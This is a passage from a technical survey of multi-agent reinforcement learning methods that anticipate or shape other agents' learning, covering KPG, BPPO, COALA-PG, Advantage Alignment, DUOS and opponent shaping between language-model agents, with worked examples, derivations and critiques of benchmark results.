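θⁱ⁽ᵏ⁾ = θⁱ + δ ∇ᵢVⁱ(θⁱ, the other agents' parameters at level k − 1).

KPG computes each level's update from the current parameters θⁱ, so the final update is still a single step. With one level, KPG is naive learning, and with two it is LookAhead with η = δ. Like LookAhead, it anticipates other agents' learning but doesn't try to shape it.

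The coordination game shows what extra levels do. At g = 4 and δ = 0.1, one update multiplies the agents' agreement u + w and their disagreement u − w by these factors:

| Levels | Agreement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (naive) | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 (LookAhead) | 2.44 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 2.95 | 0.33 |
| Unlimited | 5.00 | 0.56 |

Agents reach a shared choice faster with more levels of prediction, but prediction with any number of levels removes less disagreement than naive learning does, and two levels remove the least.

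In this game, the step-size condition for KPG's predictions to converge becomes g < 1/(2δ), and LookAhead starts to miscoordinate at the same threshold. Naive learners with the same step size avoid miscoordination up to g = 1/δ. KPG's success on benchmarks is therefore compatible with the earlier negative result, as long as the agents' steps are small enough given the penalty for a mismatch.

KPG's convergence theorems do not say whether the team reaches a good equilibrium or a safe but inferior one.

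Reddi and colleagues illustrate the method with two agents that try to meet. Each takes a step of fixed length, and its reward depends on how accurately it aims at the other's next position. A naive learner aims at where the other agent would have gone before its update, and each further level corrects part of that error. But each agent is rewarded for its own aim, so this is not quite a shared-reward problem.

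### Estimating the levels without new episodes

KPG evaluates its predicted policies without extra play. K-MAPPO, which builds on a multi-agent version of PPO, multiplies each agent's importance weight by the weights of its teammates' predicted actions. K-FACMAC, which builds on an off-policy actor-critic method, draws the teammates' actions from their predicted policies and evaluates them with the critic. Both versions ignore how the predicted policies would change which states the team visits.

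The product of weights can become noisy in large teams. If each of 26 teammates makes its recorded action 1% more likely, their combined weight is about 1.3, which exceeds PPO's usual limit of 1.2. PPO then discards that sample if its advantage is positive. So part of K-MAPPO's effect could come from filtering samples differently rather than from better prediction.

*Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* (2026) measures how bias and variance change in a one-step game as either the weight or the advantage includes more agents. As its title suggests, it favours accounting for teammates in the advantage.

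*JoMoHa* (2026) limits the noise by bounding a similar weight between 0.5 and 2. It trains two roles together: an Engineer that produces the harness (the surrounding software) and a Solver that works within it. Each role's data counts for more if the partner's recorded behaviour has become more likely under the partner's current policy. Optimisation treats the weight as a constant, so neither role is trained to shape the other. In the coordination study, every third round trains only the Solver, which gives it time to adapt to the Engineer's changes.

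### KPG's benchmark results

With two levels, K-MAPPO matched or beat the baselines on nine of 11 maps in SMAX, a fast simulator of StarCraft-style battles. It was the only method to win every battle on 3s5z and on 27m_vs_30m, where the team has 27 units. The baselines included ordinary MAPPO, independent PPO, QMIX and POLA.

POLA, the only baseline that uses shaping, did worse than K-MAPPO on all but one of the maps it was run on. This is weak evidence about shaping in general, because each run had ten million time steps in total, far less data than POLA's original experiments used.

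Two-level K-FACMAC matched or beat every baseline on eight maps of the original SMAC benchmark. On two of the hardest maps, it was the only method to win more than 5% of battles with a budget of two million steps. It also had the best final scores on four robot-control tasks.

The method's average improvement over FACMAC across tasks was 98% on SMAC and 114% on robot control. Reddi and colleagues caution that tasks on which FACMAC barely learned inflate these averages, because even a modest absolute gain on them is a very large percentage gain.

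A more serious problem with the K-FACMAC comparison is that it doesn't include FACMAC with RMSProp. The baselines used Adam, while KPG used RMSProp because Adam's running average of past gradients appeared to cancel some of KPG's benefit. That choice is reasonable for KPG, but most of the gain appears between one level and two, where the optimiser also changes.

The SMAX comparison is better controlled, since K-MAPPO and MAPPO both used Adam with the same settings and ten random seeds. Its results are the best evidence that anticipation without shaping can help a team, although the altered weights and clipping could also explain the improvement.

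Two levels increased K-FACMAC's running time by 28%, and five levels by 106%. Levels beyond the second usually brought little further benefit, though in one test the team needed more than two to find a better type of policy.

### Updating one agent at a time

A team trained by one program can update its agents in turn, so that no agent has to predict a teammate's update. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) builds on this idea. Each agent improves its policy given the earlier agents' new policies, with a penalty on large changes. The program corrects the old samples with the earlier agents' importance weights. If it solves each step exactly, the team's return never falls.

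Taking turns works well in the coordination game. Agent 1 takes a naive step, and agent 2 then takes one against the result. With x = 2gδ, the two eigenvalues of the combined update are positive and multiply to 1, and at every step size one is above 1 and the other below it. For x = 0.8 they are 2.18 and 0.46. The agents coordinate at any regret, even with steps so large that simultaneous naive learners would fail.

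Turn-taking is therefore an important missing baseline for both HLA and KPG. Naive agents would still settle on the safe action in the three-action game, though, because with small steps, taking turns leads them along almost the same path as updating simultaneously.

### Gradients through a chain of actions

Agents can also take turns acting. In *Backpropagation Through Agents* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), each agent sees the actions that earlier agents have just chosen. The method, BPPO, adds a gradient term for how an agent's action changes the action probabilities of later agents. The agents update in reverse order, so each one also accounts for its successors' new policies.

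This resembles shaping, but the derivative passes through a teammate's reaction to an action rather than through a change in the teammate's parameters, so the teammate could react this way even if it had stopped learning. The method also requires agents to see each other's choices after training, which many decentralised teams can't do.

The theorem behind the extra term appears to count the reaction twice. Suppose agent 1 plays θ plus noise, agent 2 plays agent 1's action plus its own noise, and the reward is agent 2's action. Both noises have mean 0 and variance 1, so the expected reward is θ and the correct gradient is 1. The ordinary policy gradient for agent 1 is already 1, because agent 2's sampled action includes agent 1's. The extra term adds another 1, making the total 2. BPPO gives extra weight to influencing later agents, which may be useful, but its gains can't come from a more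 accurate gradient.

Li and colleagues compared BPPO with MAPPO, with HAPPO, which updates agents in turn, and with ARMAPPO, a version of MAPPO whose agents also act in sequence. Each result averages five random seeds:

- In two matrix games with severe penalties for mismatches, BPPO was the only method in the main comparison to find the best outcome in both. ARMAPPO also succeeded once the network converted earlier actions into longer vectors.
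- On SMACv2, a more random version of SMAC, BPPO did better than the baselines in most scenarios.
- In robot control, most results were similar, but BPPO was far ahead on two tasks that divide the robot among six agents.
- In simulated football, differences were small in most short scenarios. BPPO had the best return in the five-a-side game, though every method's return was negative.

The ARMAPPO result suggests that acting in sequence, with a suitable network, is enough to solve the matrix games. BPPO's advantage over ARMAPPO on the six-agent robots is better evidence that the rest of the method helps, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the extra gradient term from that of the reversed update order.

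### Shaping a team towards something other than its reward

Shaping has a more distinct role when the outer objective differs from the team's reward. For example, Lauffer and colleagues use manipulators to steer adversarial partners towards exposing an agent's weaknesses, but each partner must remain a best response to some possible teammate.

In one example, one of the partner's actions always gives both agents −1, so an unrestricted adversary would choose it every time. The restricted adversary instead chooses an action that works well with one of the agent's options and badly with the other. The agent learns to choose its two options with equal probability, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 with any rational partner.

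The aim is to improve performance with new partners, which is different from helping a fixed team earn more.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* tested a single shaping agent in two games that reward coordination but give the players separate payoffs. In a repeated stag hunt, shaping led both players to the better outcome. In a modified prisoner's dilemma, shaping also led both players to cooperate when the shaper received an extra reward for mutual cooperation. When the shaper was instead rewarded with the sum of both payoffs, it learned to cooperate, but the other player, which did not share that objective, defected.

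## Can agents account for others' learning without second derivatives?

An agent can play against many learners throughout their training and reinforce the behaviour that preceded high rewards, instead of differentiating through a predicted learning step. The other agents' learning rules are then part of the environment, so an ordinary policy gradient accounts for them without second derivatives.

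### Learning as part of the environment

Suppose agent 2 is a naive learner that plays an episode, updates its policy, plays another episode, and so on for K updates. Agent 1 treats these K + 1 episodes as one long meta-episode. It keeps its own parameters fixed until the end, then updates them to increase its total reward over the whole sequence. Agent 2 starts each meta-episode afresh with the same learning rule, so agent 1 faces the same problem each time. If an action loses agent 1 a point now but teaches agent 2 something useful, agent 1 gets higher reward in later episodes.

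Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), which Lu and colleagues published in 2022, takes this approach. In its outer game, the state is every agent's parameters, an action is agent 1's policy for the next episode, and the reward is that episode's return. M-FOS uses one network to play and another to steer the first. According to *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Shaper, a 2024 successor, merged the two into a single recurrent network whose memory carries over between episodes. Its designers trained it with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the parameters and move towards those that score well.

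### COALA-PG

Meulemans and colleagues kept the single network but derived a policy gradient for it, called COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients).

Agent 1 chooses each action using the history of play since the first episode, whereas a naive learner uses only the current episode. The longer history includes the changes that learning causes in agent 2's behaviour between episodes. Agent 1 can infer from these changes whether agent 2 is learning and how it is changing, then adjust its own behaviour without changing its parameters.

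Most learners average their updates over a batch of episodes. COALA-PG therefore models N games that run in parallel against the same agent 2, which updates after each episode using all N games. Within an episode, the games do not affect each other. From the next episode on, an action in any game affects all of them through agent 2's update. The gradient is

∇₁J = E[ Σₙ Σₜ ∇₁ log π¹(aₙₜ | hₙₜ) (Cₙₜ + Fₜ) / N ].

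Here J is agent 1's expected total reward per game, and hₙₜ is the history of game n up to time t. Cₙₜ is the reward agent 1 has yet to collect in the current episode of that game, and Fₜ is its reward in all later episodes of all N games.

This estimator is unbiased by the usual policy gradient argument. Agent 2's update depends on θ¹ only through the play it learns from, so the update's probability given that play drops out of the derivative, just as the environment's transition probabilities do. This leaves each action's score multiplied by all the rewards that follow. An action cannot affect the other games until the next episode, so the formula omits their rewards from the current episode, which would only add noise.

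COALA-PG averages over the noise in agent 2's real updates instead of predicting them, so it avoids the compositional bias that comes from noisy predictions. The guarantee applies to the formula above, but most of the sampled experiments used PPO, whose clipping and repeated use of each batch can add bias.

The factor N also matters because each action has only about 1/N of the influence on agent 2's update. Adding the scores over all N games makes up for this. M-FOS's public code uses Cₙₜ + Fₜ/N, which gives the current episode N times too much weight. Computing a separate policy gradient for each game causes a similar imbalance. With N = 16, as in the prisoner's dilemma tests, the immediate reward can easily outweigh the benefit of shaping.

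### The same shaping term from rewards alone

The one-round game used earlier to compare estimators shows what replaces the second derivative. Each agent chooses A with probability 0.5, and agent 2 earns 1 if both choose A. Let N = 1 and η = 0.1. If both choose A, agent 2's gradient estimate is 2, so its probability of choosing A rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Otherwise the probability stays at 0.5. Suppose agent 1 earns 1 in the next round if agent 2 chooses A.

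Agent 2 next chooses A with an average probability of 0.6 if agent 1 chose A, and 0.5 if agent 1 chose B. Agent 1's scores for A and B are 2 and −2, so the average of score times next reward is ½ × 2 × 0.6 − ½ × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1. LOLA's shaping term is also 0.1, because η is 0.1 and both the mixed second derivative and the slope of V¹ in q are 1. LOLA multiplies the two agents' scores explicitly, whereas in COALA-PG agent 2's score enters through agent 2's own update and agent 1 observes only the resulting reward.

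This makes the estimate much noisier. Even with a good baseline, COALA-PG's estimate has a standard deviation of about 1 per meta-episode, so agent 1 needs about 100 meta-episodes to bring the standard error down to the size of the signal. If agent 1 knows the slope of V¹, LOLA's explicit product has a standard deviation of about 0.17, so agent 1 needs three rounds. Running more games in parallel makes LOLA's estimate more accurate, but in this example it barely changes the noise in COALA-PG's estimate.

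Meulemans and colleagues proved a general link to LOLA under two assumptions. Agent 1's policy must use only the current episode's history, and the naive learners must start from the other agents' current parameters. COALA-PG's gradient is then the total derivative of

Σₘ E[ V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δ₁θ² + … + Δₘθ²) ], summed over m = 0, 1, …, K,

where each Δθ² is the learner's actual, noisy update. LOLA-DiCE instead assumes exact gradient steps and counts only the return after the last one. With a single update, COALA-PG's objective is agent 1's current return plus the average of LOLA's objective over agent 2's noisy steps.

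### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues first studied shaping with exact gradients in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Each player received 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector received 2 and the cooperator lost 1. Agents trained only against naive learners became extortionate. Their policies resembled the zero-determinant strategies that Press and Dyson discovered in 2012, which can fix the ratio between the two players' gains.

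For a ratio of 3, one such strategy cooperates with probability 5/7 after the other player cooperates and never after the other player defects. Against a player that always cooperates, the extortioner earns 9/7 per round and the other player earns 3/7. The other player still does better by cooperating, because constant defection would earn it nothing in the long run.

When two extortionate agents trained against each other, both became cooperative because each one's policy rewarded the other for cooperating more. In a mixed pool of opponents, naive learners give agents a reason to abandon constant defection, and other learning-aware agents push them from extortion towards cooperation. Agents in mixed pools learned to cooperate with each other even when they started close to constant defection. In pools without naive learners, agents kept defecting against each other because they never saw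 anyone learn during a meta-episode.

Mutual tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium of the mixed pool either, because naive learners learn to cooperate faster against a slightly different policy. The policies that replaced it still cooperated fully with each other.

This account also led to a fix for LOLA agents that predict many steps and end up trying to extort each other. Mixing the naive gradient back into their updates improved their rewards.

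### COALA-PG with sampled play

The sampled experiments used recurrent networks and meta-episodes of 20 episodes, each ten rounds long. In the mixed pool, three quarters of the opponents were naive learners, and agents had to infer from play which kind they faced. Over five seeds, COALA-PG agents extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other. Groups that used M-FOS's gradient or a separate gradient for each game ended up defecting, as did COALA-PG groups without naive learners. When COALA-PG and M-FOS agents trained together, both earned about 0.85 per round, close to the 1 that full cooperation yields. The M-FOS agents used COALA-PG's network, so these results compare the gradient formulas, not the original systems.

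The harder test was CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a grid of 20 cells. Apples grow with probability 1 − P/3, where P is the number of dirty river cells, and stop growing once three cells are dirty. Each game starts with three dirty cells, so an agent has to clean before any apples can grow. Agents can also zap each other, which freezes the target for five steps.

COALA-PG agents earned more than the baselines, both against naive learners and against each other. Naive learners zapped less and did most of the cleaning when they faced COALA-PG agents, yet earned more than they did against baseline agents. Pairs of COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more evenly than the baselines did. The comparison against naive learners is less convincing because Meulemans and colleagues scaled the training rewards down tenfold for COALA-PG but not for the baselines.

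Lee and colleagues later reimplemented COALA-PG, which has no public code. Their version learned to exploit naive learners faster than the original, but did not reproduce its cooperation in the mixed pool.

### Advantage Alignment

Another way to avoid the second derivative is to replace the opponent's learning rule with an assumption about its choices. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, assume that each agent maximises its own return and that agent 2 favours actions with higher expected returns:

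π²(b | s) ∝ exp[ βQ²(s, b) ].

Here Q²(s, b) is agent 2's expected return after action b, averaged over agent 1's policy, and β sets how strongly agent 2 prefers better actions. When agent 1 changes its policy, the Q² values change, and so do agent 2's choices. BC-HG makes a similar assumption about its follower.

Agent 1's gradient then has an extra part, because θ¹ also affects agent 2's action probabilities:

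E[ Σₖ γᵏ Aₖ¹ ∇₁ log π²(bₖ | sₖ) ].

The assumption turns ∇₁ log π² into β∇₁Q²(sₖ, bₖ) minus a term that depends only on the state. That term averages to zero when multiplied by agent 1's advantage. Since Q² is an expected return, the policy gradient formula gives its derivative as a sum of γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aₜ² ∇₁ log π¹(aₜ | sₜ) over later steps t. Collecting everything that multiplies agent 1's score at time t, and dropping the outer discount as many implementations do, gives the modified advantage

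A*ₜ = Aₜ¹ + βγ ( Σₖ<ₜ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aₖ¹ ) Aₜ².

The additional γ in front only rescales β. This formula multiplies the two agents' advantages and needs only agent 1's score, whereas LOLA's estimator multiplies both agents' scores. A* can therefore replace the ordinary advantage in PPO. The derivation omits agent 1's effect on Q² within the same round, so the extra term is zero in one-shot games.

The sum over past advantages measures whether play has gone better or worse than expected for agent 1. Agent 1 reinforces actions that help agent 2 if play has gone better, and actions that hurt agent 2 if it has gone worse.

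With the payoffs from the original LOLA experiment, cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Suppose both players choose at random, only immediate rewards count, β = 1 and γ = 0.9. Cooperating then has an advantage of −0.5 for agent 1 and, on average, +1 for agent 2. If agent 2 has just cooperated, agent 1's previous advantage averages +1, so A* for cooperating is −0.5 + 0.81 = 0.31. If agent 2 has just defected, that average is −1, so A* is −0.5 − 0.81 = −1.31. Agent 1 therefore learns to cooperate after agent 2 cooperates and defect after it defects, much like tit-for-tat.

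Duque and colleagues show that LOLA's shaping term also becomes a product of advantages if agent 2's score vectors for all states and actions are orthonormal. No ordinary policy meets this condition exactly, because the probability-weighted scores in each state sum to zero, which makes the score vectors linearly dependent. So the theorem is best read as showing that LOLA's term resembles a product of advantages.

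"Advantage Alignment Algorithms" also claims that Advantage Alignment preserves every Nash equilibrium. This is true of deterministic equilibria, where all the advantages along the path of play are zero, but not of all equilibria. Suppose agent 2 decides whether to give agent 1 a point, then agent 1 decides whether to give agent 2 a point, and neither loses points by giving. It is an equilibrium for both to decide by coin flip, but the extra term pushes agent 1 to give more often after it has received a point.

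Agents trained with Advantage Alignment learned a policy close to tit-for-tat in 16-round prisoner's dilemmas. In the Coin Game, they cooperated with each other and resisted defectors. The largest test was Commons Harvest, where apples stop growing back if the agents strip a patch bare. Five copies of the trained agent played alongside two exploiters. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a strong exploiter baseline scores 1, Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63, compared with 0.94 for the best baselines. That was the best of ten seeds, so a typical run may score lower than 1.63.

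Lee and colleagues did not reproduce the prisoner's dilemma result in any of their six runs. The code for that experiment is not public and the original paper does not state the payoffs, so the failures may be due to errors in their reconstruction.

### The investment simulation

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* extends the formula to many agents by summing the products over all the other agents. It applies the method to InvestESG, a simulation of five companies and three investors over 100 years in which companies can spend capital to reduce climate risk. The original settings posed little dilemma, because even very strong incentives to protect the climate barely changed the outcome, but making mitigation 70 times as effective created one.

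Advantage Alignment agents ended with more total wealth than PPO agents, including those with climate incentives. They also spent less on mitigation and still reached the lowest possible final climate risk, 0.48. Advantage Alignment found the best outcome with up to ten agents, while PPO agents that maximised the sum of all rewards failed to find it once there were more than two companies and two investors. Each run took about four hours on one graphics processor.

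Because all the companies shared one set of parameters and all the investors shared another, the results are evidence about a jointly trained economy more than about firms that learn separately. The PPO agents did not share parameters, because sharing made them perform worse.

The paper's explanation of the result does not require agents to influence each other's learning. A critic lags behind an improving policy, so it underestimates returns and the advantages are positive on average. If the sum of past advantages in A* averages b, the extra term includes βγb times the other agents' advantages, which acts as a bonus for helping them. At βγb = 1, the agents act as if they maximised the sum of everyone's rewards. The bonus fades as the critic catches up.

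This explanation assumes that returns are rising. When self-interested learners move towards mutual defection, their returns fall and a lagging critic overestimates those returns. The same term should then favour actions that harm others.

### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* trains two copies of the two-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2 to play repeated games. Each chooses an action by producing a single token, such as C or D. The naive player's prompt contains the rules and the last round's actions. The shaper's prompt also contains a running count of how often each outcome has occurred.

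A trial consists of five parallel games, each with five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive player updates with PPO after every episode, while the shaper updates only after the whole trial. The table gives average rewards per round in 100 games after training.

| Game | Two naive players (each) | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
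| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The shaping results come from five seeds per game. Shapers did about as well against opponents that initially cooperated 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Giving a naive player a summary of past play did not produce the same effect.

The prisoner's dilemma result goes beyond ordinary extortion, because the opponent could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting. It had probably stopped trying defection, much as the agent in Escape Room kept pulling the lever after its reward fell. A learner that explored more might have escaped this exploitation. The opponent in matching pennies could also have guaranteed an average of zero by choosing at random.

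### A learned update rule

Lee and colleagues call their learned update rule DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping). After each 20-round match, a network receives a summary of play in each state, including how often the state occurred, how often the opponent cooperated there, and the agent's own probability of cooperating and average reward. The network outputs a change to the agent's log-odds of cooperating in that state.

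Each simulated lifetime in training lasts 100 matches and starts from a random policy. Training adds noise to the rule's outputs and reinforces changes that preceded higher returns, so it does not differentiate through either agent's learning. The opponents are copies of the agent (40%), naive learners (40%), and players that almost always cooperate or almost always defect (10% each). A later stage adds opponents trained to exploit the current rule, which reduced the rule's exploitability in matching pennies from 0.376 to 0.144.

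In the prisoner's dilemma, naive learners facing DUOS increased their cooperation from about half the rounds to 92.9% by the end of 50 matches, when DUOS itself was cooperating in only 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues used DUOS's final policy from the first match onwards, the learners cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. This is good evidence of shaping, since the final policy did not produce the high cooperation without the earlier policy changes.

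Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of rounds. Training directly encourages cooperation because it credits each copy with the average of both agents' returns.

In a tournament of five games, DUOS had the highest normalised average, 0.815, followed by Shaper with 0.713 and M-FOS with 0.614. DUOS finished first only in the prisoner's dilemma. Without retraining, the rule trained on that game came third in chicken and fifth of seven in stag hunt. A separate rule for the Coin Game was almost identical to REINFORCE, so it showed no sign of shaping.

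### Compared with explicit differentiation

The methods differ in what they need to know about agent 2 and in how much of its learning they cover:

| Method | Information about agent 2 | Play per update | Learning steps covered | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA-DiCE | Parameters or a model of them, rewards, learning rule | K + 1 batches, mostly simulated | K | Products of both agents' scores |
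| COALA-PG | Observed play | 40,960 episodes in the prisoner's dilemma | 19 in the prisoner's dilemma, up to 99 in CleanUp-lite | Weak effect of each action on later rewards |
| Advantage Alignment | Actions and rewards, to train a critic | An ordinary batch | None, because it assumes an immediate response | Errors in both critics |
| DUOS, once trained | Observed actions | One 20-round match | Up to 100 during training | Few rounds per match |

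In the prisoner's dilemma, COALA-PG trains for 3,000 updates, which use about 123 million ten-round episodes per agent. Each update uses far fewer episodes than one of POLA's, and the trained agent can shape a new learner without updating its own parameters again. But training requires many learners that start over in every meta-episode, which in practice means a simulator. DUOS has the same requirement, and its training also uses the exact value of each pair of policies.

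Looking further ahead also adds noise, as in LOLA-DiCE. In the longest CleanUp-lite meta-episodes, an early action's score multiplies rewards from almost 6,400 later steps.

Advantage Alignment needs the least play and the simplest code, but it cannot plan to influence a learner in stages, such as by cooperating first and exploiting it later. It also needs agent 2's rewards, so Duque and colleagues made both players' valuations public in their negotiation game to avoid giving it an unfair advantage over PPO.

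Meulemans and colleagues expect explicit differentiation to work well when agent 1 has an accurate model of the other agent's learning, because the derivative then provides detailed information that agent 1 would otherwise learn slowly by trial and error. If the model is inaccurate, the derivative can mislead agent 1, and learning from observed rewards may be safer. They did not test COALA-PG against LOLA because the comparison would be unfair. A LOLA agent's entire training would fit into one meta-episode, so COALA-PG could practise against it many times, while the LOLA agent would never see COALA-PG update.
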